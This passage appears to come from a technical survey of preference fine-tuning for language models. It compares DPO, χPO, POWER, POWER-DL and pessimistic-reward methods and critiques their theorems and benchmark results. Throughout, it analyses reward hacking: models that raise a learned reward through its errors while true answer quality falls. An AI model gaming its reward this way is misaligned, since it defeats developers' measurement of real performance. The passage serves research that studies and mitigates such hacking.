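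Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain why on-policy training forgets less. Suppose the initial model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. Of all the policies that are always correct, the closest to the initial model is the one that keeps its correct answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its distance from the initial model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log \frac{1}{p}$$

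If the initial model is right 30% of the time, the nearest policy that is always right has a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from it. If training instead makes the model always give a teacher's solution that it would have written once in a million attempts, the divergence is 13.8 nats, even though both policies always answer correctly. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it tends toward the nearer policy, while imitation moves the model toward the examples however far away they are. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this tendency of reinforcement learning for an idealized policy class and a reward that is either 0 or 1.

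To test whether distance governs forgetting, they used a small network that had learned to classify digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones, and counted any digit of the right parity as correct. Many different ways of answering were therefore perfect. The KL divergence from the initial network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Changes in the network's weights explained at most 58%. Supervised training on the perfect labeling closest to the initial network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. For language models, the KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation. (This is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the reverse of the divergence in the formula, but the two predicted forgetting almost equally well in the small network.)

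Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across their runs. The divergences were hundreds of nats in some Countdown runs and below 10 in some of the others, so pooling the tasks may have obscured a closer relationship within each one. Their result for self-generated answers also seems to contradict the formula, because a model's own correct answers are samples from the closest perfect policy. The likely explanation is that they sampled only five answers per question and trained on them repeatedly, which can teach a model the exact wording. The 1-billion-parameter model that lost 34.6 points had moved 39 nats from its starting point, compared with 4 nats with GRPO.

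These experiments mostly compare reinforcement learning with imitation, but one of Shenfeld and colleagues' tests includes a preference method. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with SimPO, using correct answers as the chosen responses and another model's incorrect answers as the rejected ones. The model lost about as much of its other abilities as it did with imitation. Reinforcing only the model's own correct answers caused as little loss as GRPO. The source of the responses therefore mattered more than whether training made some of them less likely. The test covered only one model and one task, but it shows that offline preference training can damage other abilities even when every label is correct.

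After imitation training on Countdown, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. After GRPO, it was 42.0%. The score of zero suggests that the model had started answering every request as if it were a puzzle, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was forgetting and how much was a change in answer format.

### What more labels would show

A benchmark drop alone doesn't identify Type II reward hacking, since each of the four causes can produce one. A smaller drop after a change of method doesn't identify it either. This makes it hard to use benchmark scores to test POWER-DL, Rashidinejad and Tian's full remedy.

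A more direct test would be to correct the labels and train again, changing nothing else. A developer could collect nine independent labels for every pair, then train two copies of the same initial model on the same pairs for the same number of updates. One copy would use a single label per pair and the other the majority label, which is wrong much less often. If chance errors caused the lost abilities, the copy trained on majority labels should lose less ability. Forgetting should be about the same in both copies, because they see the same responses and receive the same number of updates. Both could still lose a skill that the judges don't value, or shift toward a format that the judges consistently prefer.

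In this test, consistent labels could move the model further than noisy ones, which might itself increase forgetting, so the developer would have to compare how far each copy moved from the initial model. The nine labels would also have to come from different judges.

None of these studies ran such a test. Zhang and colleagues did the reverse when they flipped labels at random, but they measured only the quality of the model's dialogue. A gold reward model like the one Gao and colleagues used would make the experiment affordable, because it could supply any number of labels with a known error rate.

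## Penalties for distance and pessimism about rewards

Developers can try to keep a model away from untested responses by penalizing its distance from the initial model or by lowering the scores of responses that the preference data barely cover. The distance penalty requires only the initial model, but it won't keep the final model near the data unless the initial model's responses resemble the data.

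### What the KL penalty controls

When rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the exact optimum under a KL penalty can make a response up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the initial model, or about 22,000 times at $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. DPO does not guarantee even this limit. PPO estimates the KL divergence on responses it has just sampled, so the penalty grows if the model starts giving answers that the initial model rarely gives. DPO computes probability ratios only for responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues construct a case with three responses, of which the initial model gives only the first two. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both of these. The DPO loss is unaffected, because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$, each of the two responses gets $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its optimal probability, and the other 63%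 goes to the third response. The KL divergence is then infinite, because the initial model never gives the third response. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite but could be very large.

Song and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the dataset and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh, unlabeled samples from the current model. It beat DPO on summarization and kept the trained model closer to the initial one. (Yuan and colleagues' HyPO is an unrelated method.)

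Even a KL penalty computed on fresh samples can fail if the learned reward sometimes has very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Suppose, for example, that a response's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A model could give responses with errors above a million in one answer out of 1,000 and leave its other answers unchanged. The average learned reward would rise by at least 1,000 with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats, while the average quality of the answers would barely change. If the probability fell as $e^{-t}$ instead, the same shift would require a KL divergence of about 1,000 nats. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, so this problem is more of a concern for future reward models than for current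 ones.

When the errors are better behaved, a KL penalty can be enough without any added pessimism. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, fit a reward by maximum likelihood and optimize it as it stands. They prove that the result comes within $\varepsilon$ of the regularized optimum once the number of comparisons reaches

$$\frac{6}{\beta}\, e^{2/\beta + 1}\; C_{\text{ref}}\; \frac{\log(N_{\mathcal R}/\delta)}{\varepsilon}, \qquad C_{\text{ref}} = \max_{x, y, y'} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)\,\mu(y' \mid x)}$$

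Here $N_{\mathcal R}$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The coverage term $C_{\text{ref}}$ concerns the initial model, so it measures the initial-data shift. Coverage of the initial model is relevant because every possible optimum's probabilities are within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the initial model's. Data that cover the initial model therefore also cover the optimum, though perhaps poorly.

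In the first section's example with four responses, $C_{\text{ref}}$ is $25^2 = 625$. The factor in front of the last fraction is then about 75,000 at $\beta = 1$ and $5 \times 10^{13}$ at $\beta = 0.1$. If the data had come from the initial model, both figures would be 625 times smaller, but the second would still be far larger than any real dataset. Wu and colleagues tested the approach only in small simulations with six actions, mostly collecting data during training.

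### A chi-squared penalty

χPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, changes one function in the DPO loss. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, χPO uses $\phi(z) = z + \log z$:

$$L_{\chi\text{PO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\!\left[\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}\right) - \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)\right]$$

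The clip keeps the difference between $-2R$ and $2R$. The extra $z$ corresponds to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which up to constants is

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The logarithm is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to exactly zero, where DPO's conversion from rewards to policies fails. With both terms, the optimum makes no response more than about $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the initial model. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is roughly 11, up to a constant, compared with 22,000 for KL alone.

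The reason for choosing this divergence is statistical. Let $\epsilon^2$ be the learned reward's average squared error on the initial model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on another policy's responses is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[|\hat r - r^*|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{C^\pi\, \epsilon^2}$$

So $C^\pi$ limits how much a policy can gain from errors in the reward. The penalty $\beta C^\pi$ grows faster than this limit, and the possible gain minus the penalty never exceeds $\epsilon^2/(4\beta)$, however far the policy moves. (The full proof uses errors in reward differences, since comparisons reveal nothing else.) For any competing policy $\pi^\dagger$, Huang and colleagues obtain

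$$J(\pi^\dagger) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{C^{\pi^\dagger} \epsilon^2} + \beta\, C^{\pi^\dagger} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{\beta}$$

With $n$ comparisons and a well-chosen $\beta$, the shortfall shrinks as $\sqrt{C^{\pi^\dagger}/n}$, multiplied by a factor that includes $e^{2R}$. That factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which a far better response wins almost every comparison, so the size of the gap is hard to estimate from the labels. The guarantee also requires a single true reward. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, no method can achieve a comparable guarantee based on the coverage of one good policy.

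An example with four responses and $n$ comparisons illustrates the difference from DPO. The table uses $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$. There is a fair chance that neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ appears in the data, and a learner choosing between two candidate reward functions may then pick the one that wrongly gives $a_2$ a reward of 1.

| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Initial model | DPO | χPO |
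| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a_0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 4.3% | 99.4% |
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.05% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.05% | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 49.9% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| Expected true reward | | | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

DPO would work here with a larger $\beta$; at 0.15, the trained model would give $a_0$ 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to make DPO fail at every $\beta$. Rashidinejad and Tian also object that the example changes how the model treats responses that never appear in the data, which gradient training would not do if each response had its own parameter. That is a fair criticism of the example, but language models share parameters among responses, so training does change how they treat unseen ones.

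### Why the two results are compatible

Rashidinejad and Tian's Proposition 1, the Type I result, includes χPO among the methods that fail. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the initial model wrote both responses in every pair. Under that assumption, $C^\pi$ measures how well the data cover a policy. If other models wrote the data, $C^\pi$ measures only the policy's distance from the initial model. In the first section's example, $C^\pi$ for the final model is 1.2, but it would be 20.8 with the data distribution in the denominator.

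The same thing happens in Instance 1 of the Type I example. The initial model produces option 3 a third of the time, so if it had generated 1,000 pairs, about 222 would have compared option 3 with option 1, and one wrong label would hardly have mattered. In the actual data, option 3 appears about once. For the best attainable policy, $C^\pi$ is 1.3 with the initial model in the denominator and 91 with the data distribution in the denominator.

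Even the correct denominator would not give a useful guarantee here. Under the cap on $\theta$, every policy gives option 3 at least 21% of the time, so the data cover even the best attainable policy poorly.

Experiments by Rashidinejad and Tian are consistent with this reading. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, using UltraFeedback and a smaller dataset, HelpSteer2.

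| Source of the responses | Initial model | DPO | χPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other sources (HelpSteer2) | 8.0 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Other models (UltraFeedback) | 4.8 | 22.5 | 13.2 |
| Initial model (HelpSteer2 prompts) | 33.4 | 40.9 | 42.1 |
| Initial model (UltraFeedback prompts) | 33.4 | 44.2 | 44.3 |

χPO keeps up with DPO when the initial model wrote the responses and falls well behind when it did not. The initial models in the first two rows were also much weaker, though, and staying close to a weak model costs more.

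In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, χPO helped even outside its assumptions. They trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using comparisons from a dataset that is older than Pythia. With $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With $\beta = 0.005$, DPO's win rate fell to 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO's stayed above 50%. χPO was much less sensitive to long training and a badly chosen $\beta$, but hardly better than DPO at the usual settings.

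### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Instead of penalizing distance more heavily, a learner can doubt the reward itself. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, choose the policy that does best under an adversarial reward. The adversary wants the policy to score badly, but it pays for any reward that fits the comparisons poorly. In the notation used here, with $L(r)$ for the reward-model loss, the problem is

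$$\max_\pi \min_r \;\; L(r) + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The weight $\eta$ sets how strongly the adversary lowers the policy's score. The baseline policy $\pi'$ is included because comparisons determine only differences in reward. If the data contain little information about a response, the adversary can lower its reward while barely worsening the fit to the data, so the policy gains nothing from choosing it.

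Solving this directly would mean training two models against each other. Under suitable conditions the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter, and for a fixed reward the best policy is the familiar $\pi_r$. Its penalized reward equals $\beta \log Z(x)$. The baseline's expected reward is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})] + \beta \log Z(x)$. Subtracting one from the other cancels $Z(x)$, and the whole problem becomes

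$$\min_\pi \;\; L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term is ordinary supervised training on the baseline's responses. Developers had already added such a term to DPO for stability, and this derivation gives a reason for it. The supervised term changes the direction of the gradient for each pair, whereas changing $\beta$ in DPO only rescales it.

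Liu and colleagues give an example in which responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison prefers $a$ to $b$. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the probability of $b$ is zero, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between $a$ and $c$. One solution gives $a$ and $c$ half of the time each, for an average true reward of 0.5. The initial model gave $c$ only 10% of the time and had an average true reward of 0.675. With the supervised term on $a$ added, the only solution is to always answer $a$.

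This approach requires the data to cover the baseline $\pi'$, but the initial model need not have written the data. The chosen responses are a safe baseline whoever wrote them. They make up half of the dataset's responses, so no response can be more than twice as common among them as in the data overall. If the initial model's responses were the baseline instead, the guarantee would again depend on the initial-data shift.

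The proof also requires certain convexity conditions, roughly that a blend of two permitted models is also permitted. Huang and colleagues point out that language models don't satisfy these conditions, and show that DPO with a supervised term can fail without them. The guarantee is therefore much less secure for actual training than for the idealized problem.

### POWER

Rashidinejad and Tian's method POWER uses the same adversarial idea but removes the initial model from the objective. Their reason is that any penalty on distance from the initial model discourages good policies that lie far from it, even if the data cover those policies well. In place of the KL penalty they use *weighted entropy*, a quantity that Silviu Guiaşu introduced in 1971:

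$$H_w(\pi) = -\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many responses, and the weights $w(y)$ set how much each response contributes. The full objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_r \;\; L(r) + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] + \beta H_w(\pi)\Big)$$

For a fixed reward, the best policy satisfies $r(x, y) = \beta\, w(y) \log \pi(y \mid x) + \beta\, w(y)$, plus a constant that cancels within each pair. Rashidinejad and Tian substitute this into the objective, set $w(y) = 1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and take the chosen responses as the baseline. With $q(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) / |y|$ for a response's average log-probability per token, the practical loss is then

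$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,q(y^+) - q(y^-) + \kappa\,]\big) + \eta\beta\, q(y^+)\Big], \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{|y^+|} - \frac{1}{|y^-|}$$

POWER's loss compares the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, as SimPO's does, so a response doesn't gain or lose merely by being long. Unlike SimPO, POWER has a supervised term, and its margin $\kappa$ follows from the derivation instead of being fixed. This margin is tiny for long responses, such as 0.005 when the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 200.

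Theorem 1 states that, with high probability, POWER does nearly as well as any policy $\pi$ that the data cover:

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\gtrsim\; J(\pi) - \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big(\big([C^\pi_\mu]^2 + 1\big)\,\tilde R^2\, \iota + \log(L|\mathcal V|)\Big)$$

$C^\pi_\mu$ is a concentrability coefficient defined in terms of the actual data distribution $\mu$, so the data may come from any source. It is small if the comparisons allow a precise estimate of the difference in reward between $\pi$ and the baseline. $\tilde R$ is $1 + e^R$, $\iota$ grows with the complexity of the class of reward functions, $L$ is the longest permitted response, and $|\mathcal V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

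The length weights keep the last term small. With 2,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, $\log(L|\mathcal V|)$ is about 19, whereas ordinary entropy could reach $L \log |\mathcal V|$, or about 23,500. A KL penalty would replace this term with the divergence between $\pi$ and the initial model, which has no upper limit. The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that training solves the adversarial problem exactly. The guarantee applies to the practical loss only where exchanging the maximum and the minimum is valid.

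### POWER on the two small examples

Proposition 4 applies the practical loss to the two types of reward hacking. In Instance 1 of the Type I example, the judge wrongly preferred the bad option 3 to option 1 once in $N$ comparisons. Writing $\theta$ for $\theta(3)$, the slope of POWER's objective (the negative of the loss) is

$$\beta\left[\frac{\sigma(\beta(1 - \theta))}{N} + \eta\left(\frac{1}{N} - \frac{e^\theta}{1 + e + e^\theta}\right)\right]$$

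The first term is the pull of the stray label, which is at most $1/N$. The supervised term pulls the other way, because almost all the chosen responses are option 1 or 2 and raising their probability lowers that of option 3. The downward pull wins for every $\theta$ if

$$\eta > \frac{2 + e}{N - (2 + e)}$$

For $N = 1{,}000$, a weight of 0.0047 is enough for POWER to reach the best attainable policy, which has a true reward of 0.58. DPO's policy has a true reward of 0.42.

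The success on this example comes entirely from the supervised term. A similar calculation shows that adding a supervised term to plain DPO also solves the example, and Proposition 1 does not list that combination among the failures. The weights in the entropy have no effect here because all three options have the same length.

In the Type II example option 3 is good, and the stray label goes against it. The slope becomes

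$$-\beta\left[\frac{\sigma(\beta\theta)}{N} + \eta\,\frac{e^\theta}{2 + e^\theta}\right]$$

Both terms are now negative. For every positive $\beta$ and nonnegative $\eta$, POWER lowers $\theta(3)$ to 0 and the true reward falls from 0.58 to 0.33, exactly as with DPO.

Correcting the label would not help POWER, just as it would not help DPO plus a supervised term. At the weight of 0.0047 that solves the Type I example, POWER would still lower $\theta(3)$ to 0. The supervised term favors whatever the data often mark as chosen, whether the rare alternative is good or bad.

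### Estimating uncertainty with several models

PEPO, a method from Barla and colleagues, measures disagreement between models, so it can be used without knowing the data's source. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the language model on each, using a slightly cautious version of DPO. To answer a prompt, it draws a response from one of these models and accepts it with a probability that depends on the lowest score any of them gives it, so it rarely accepts a response that only one model favors. If the models share few likely answers to a prompt, PEPO has to draw many times, which makes it slow on prompts where uncertainty is high.

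PEPO's guarantee requires the data to give good coverage only of the policy PEPO is compared against, and it makes no assumption about who wrote the data. However, it holds only when prompts and responses are treated as separate cases, with no generalization between them. In practice, PEPO improved on DPO for several models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

A single stray comparison would appear in only one subset. In Instance 2 of the Type I example, the other models would keep their low score for the bad option, so taking the lowest score would preserve the initial model. In the Type II example, one model would lower its score for the good option, and that lowest score would again be the one used.

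Other methods train several reward models and combine their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common rules from one formula. If the reward of a response is uncertain, with distribution $p$, the pessimistic score is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

This quantity approaches the average of the models' scores as $\beta$ grows, and the lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, it is exactly $m - s^2/(2\beta)$, which matches the popular rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

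In the first section's example, response C had ten comparisons, which gave its reward a standard error of about 0.63. At $\beta = 0.1$, this rule would subtract 2.0 from its score. With 250 comparisons, it would subtract only 0.08. The formula uses the same $\beta$ for the KL penalty and the pessimism, so a weaker KL penalty brings stronger pessimism. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients need not be equal. They ran no experiments, and they stress that the variance has to reflect how wrong the reward models are. Reward models trained on similar data can agree on the same mistake.

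### What caution costs

A cautious method can fail to use good evidence. Suppose the initial model gives a certain response 0.1% of the time, and that this response has a true reward of 1 while all others have a reward of 0. The data come from another model and include enough comparisons of this response to leave no doubt about its reward. The optimum under a KL penalty gives the response 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, but only 13% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$. The optimum under χPO's combined penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ gives it only 0.9% of the time, and more comparisons would not change this. If the initial model had generated the data, the response would have been rare in them, and this caution would make more sense.

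Reducing $\beta$ would help with this prompt, but Rashidinejad and Tian note that it could cause overoptimization on another prompt where the data are poor, because the same $\beta$ applies to both.

The trade-off also appears in training with a separate reward model. *ODIN* (2024), a study of reward models that favor long answers, found that a stronger KL penalty prevented excessive length but also lowered the win score, because the model stayed closer to the initial model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one trained to be pessimistic. Policies trained with the ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, while those trained with the pessimistic one did better without it. When the reward scores already account for uncertainty, a distance penalty may limit improvement and add little protection.

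In *Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper from June 2026, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues report, more surprisingly, that cautious offline training made reward hacking worse in later online training. They trained Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback using DPO with $\beta$ at 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each of the three models online on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. The true reward was the share of correct answers.

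To measure hacking, they divided the learned and true rewards by their starting values, subtracted the true reward from the learned one, and added up the difference over the periods when it was positive. The total rose with $\beta$, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. They attribute this to a high $\beta$ leaving the model with less varied responses, on which the reward models disagree more.

This is weak evidence. The experiment used only three settings and reported no repeated runs, and three unrelated numbers come out in increasing order one time in six. The difference between the rewards was negative for most of the training, which is the opposite of what hacking should produce. In one run it swung to about −3 million, probably because a starting value was close to zero. The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. The entropy of the models' responses, a measure of their variety, was nearly the same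 in all three cases, and the derivation in the paper's appendix implies that entropy rises with $\beta$ rather than falls. The penalty during online training also got stronger as $\beta$ increased, so the experiment can't separate the effect of cautious offline training from that of cautious online training.

A more modest conclusion, that the best degree of caution depends on the later task, has better support, though from simulated robots rather than language models. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chose one optimistic and one pessimistic policy for each of four offline datasets, covering two simulated bodies, and trained both policies online for another 100,000 steps. The better starting point depended on whether the online task was new or the same as the offline one. A developer who sets the degree of caution during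 offline training may therefore have to choose it before knowing what the model will do next.

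## Dynamic labels and the test of the two-type account

POWER fixes the Type I example but still causes the full damage in the Type II example. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore add a second mechanism, *dynamic labels*, and call the combination POWER-DL. Dynamic labels are meant to reduce the influence of preference labels where the data are sparse, so that the model keeps the preference it started with.

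### A label that follows the model

Consider two responses, $y^1$ and $y^0$. This pair makes up a share $n$ of all comparisons in the dataset, and $y^1$ wins a share $p > ½$ of the pair's comparisons. The model gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{\theta(y)}$, and it prefers $y^1$ to $y^0$ with probability $\sigma(d)$, where $d = \theta(y^1) - \theta(y^0)$. Rashidinejad and Tian simplify POWER for this analysis by setting $\beta = 1$ and leaving out the supervised term.

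They attach a label $l$ to the pair. At $l = 1$ training uses the recorded preferences, at $l = 0$ it reverses them, and values in between mix the two. The preference that training aims for is then

$$q = p\,l + (1-p)(1-l)$$

and a gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the gap by

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + \alpha n\,\big[q_t - \sigma(d_t)\big]$$

The step is zero when the target equals the model's current preference. Solving $q = \sigma(d)$ for the label gives what Rashidinejad and Tian call the stationary label:

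$$\bar l = \frac{\sigma(d) - (1-p)}{2p - 1}$$

Each label starts at 1 and moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way to its stationary value at every step:

$$l_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,l_t + \gamma\,\bar l_t \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,q_t + \gamma\,\sigma(d_t)$$

So the model and the target move toward each other, and learning stops when they meet. The target moves at the same speed for every pair, but the model moves at a speed proportional to $n$. The model therefore covers most of the distance for common pairs and changes little for rare ones.

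### A rare pair and a common pair

Whenever a step adds $\alpha n(q - \sigma(d))$ to the gap, it takes $\gamma(q - \sigma(d))$ off the target. The two changes stay in proportion throughout training, so

$$d_t - d_0 = \frac{\alpha n}{\gamma}\,(p - q_t) = \frac{\alpha n}{\gamma}\,(2p-1)(1 - l_t)$$

The gap can therefore move by at most $\alpha n/\gamma$ times the distance between the model's initial preference and the data.

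In one example, the dataset has 1,000 comparisons, $\alpha = 1$, and the initial model prefers $y^1$ 27% of the time for each of two pairs. The rare pair appears once, and $y^1$ wins. The common pair appears 500 times, and $y^1$ wins 73% of those comparisons. The table gives the model's preference for $y^1$ after training converges.

| $\gamma$ | Rare pair (data: 100%) | Common pair (data: 73%) |
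| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 27% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 28% | 69% |
| 0.001 | 40% | 73% |
| 0 (ordinary labels) | Approaches 100% | 73% |

At $\gamma = 0.01$, dynamic labels work as intended. The model nearly ignores the single comparison and learns most of what the 500 comparisons show. At $\gamma = 0.1$, it also moves only slightly more than halfway toward the data on the common pair.

Theorem 2 is the formal version. Its first half says that if a pair's frequency is at most $\mu_l$ and $\gamma \ge \alpha\mu_l/\epsilon$, the gap changes by at most $\epsilon$. This follows directly from the identity above. The second half concerns pairs with a frequency of at least $\mu_h$, for $\gamma$ up to about $0.39\,\alpha\mu_h$. It says that after training for a time $T$,

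$$\big(\sigma(d_T) - p\big)^2 \le e^{-\alpha c n T}, \qquad c = \min\{\sigma(d_0)(1-\sigma(d_0)),\; p(1-p)\}$$

This bound is too strong. The common pair with $\gamma = 0.1$ meets the conditions, and after 100 steps the bound would put the model within one percentage point of 73%. But the model never gets past 52%, because the target has fallen to that level by the time the model reaches it. The error is near the end of the proof, which replaces $e^{-c}$ with $e^{-c\alpha nT}$. This step requires the second term to be at least as large as the first, but it is smaller when $\alpha nT > 1$. The weaker claim that the model gets close to the data on pairs with large $\alpha n/\gamma$ does hold.

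### The supervised term removes the protection

The rare pair in the table is the stray comparison from the Type II example, in which the good option 3 loses once to option 1. Dynamic labels alone solve that example, since with $\gamma = 0.1$ and no supervised term, the expected true reward falls only from 0.576 to 0.574.

POWER-DL also has POWER's supervised term, which Theorem 2 leaves out. As in plain POWER, that term lowers the probability of option 3 whatever the label on the stray comparison. Rashidinejad and Tian don't work through this case, but their objective implies that any positive weight $\eta$ eventually brings the model down to the uniform policy, which has a true reward of 0.33.

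Stopping early doesn't help, because no single choice of $\eta$ and training length gets the best result in both the Type I and Type II examples. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the supervised term takes about 3,400 steps to remove the bad option 3 in Instance 1 of the Type I example, but only about 2,300 to bring the good option 3 down to its minimum in the Type II example, since the push is proportional to the option's probability. Rashidinejad and Tian leave a joint analysis of POWER and dynamic labels to future work.

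### What changes with real preference data

In most language-model datasets, a given pair of responses occurs only once, so there is no win rate to estimate. Rashidinejad and Tian set $p = 1$ for whichever response won. This makes the constant $c$ zero, and the second half of Theorem 2 then bounds the squared error only by 1.

The frequency $n$ also stops being informative, because it is the same for every pair. Rarity could still matter through generalization. If many similar pairs agree, training on them raises the model's preference for the chosen response before the label falls, which does not happen for an isolated pair. This is plausible, but it means that the labels depend on how easily the model learns a pair, so a correct label on a difficult question could fall along with a wrong one.

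Timing is another problem. The pseudocode updates every label at every step. For the 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs and a batch size of 128, that would mean evaluating about 480 batches after each update. Since Rashidinejad and Tian say that their method needs no expensive computation, they probably updated only the labels in the current batch. In that case a rare pair's label also changes rarely, and the identity becomes

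$$d_t - d_0 = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,(p - q_t)$$

The frequency cancels out, so relative to what the model learns from each pair, the label of a rare pair would fade no sooner than the label of a common one.

Labels would also have little time to fall. With existing UltraFeedback data, Rashidinejad and Tian chose $\gamma = 0.1$ and two passes. If each pair's label is updated once per pass, it is 1 on the first pass and between 0.9 and 1 on the second. Across their four Llama settings, no label could fall below about 0.66 before the last pass. This is close to ordinary label smoothing, which treats a fixed share of labels as wrong.

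The pseudocode differs from the theory in two more ways. It starts the labels at 0, which would reverse every preference and is presumably a misprint. It also leaves $\beta$ out of the label update, so with the $\beta$ of 10 or 20 used for HelpSteer2, the label does not approach the value that sets the gradient to zero.

### Results on chat benchmarks

Rashidinejad and Tian tested POWER-DL against 13 other methods on Llama-3-8B. With existing data, they fine-tuned the base model on public conversations and then trained it on about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 or 61,000 from UltraFeedback. With self-generated data, they started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sampled ten responses per HelpSteer2 prompt or five per UltraFeedback prompt, and kept the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. They tuned each method separately and chose the hyperparameters whose models ranked validation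 pairs best.

The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts for which GPT-4 is also the judge.

| Method | HelpSteer2, existing | HelpSteer2, self-generated | UltraFeedback, existing | UltraFeedback, self-generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial model | 8.0 / 2.4 | 33.4 / 23.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 33.4 / 23.0 |
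| DPO | 18.5 / 10.0 | 40.9 / 29.6 | 22.5 / 13.3 | 44.2 / 38.4 |
| SimPO | 25.4 / 13.7 | 43.2 / 32.6 | 24.4 / 16.4 | 43.2 / 26.8 |
| POWER | 29.6 / 19.0 | 43.5 / 31.5 | 23.7 / 16.0 | 46.9 / 38.0 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 / 21.5 | 47.2 / 34.8 | 27.0 / 17.3 | 49.0 / 41.5 |

POWER-DL has the best score in seven of the eight columns. The exception is Arena-Hard with self-generated HelpSteer2 data, where χPO reached 35.8. This is a strong result for POWER-DL as a practical method.

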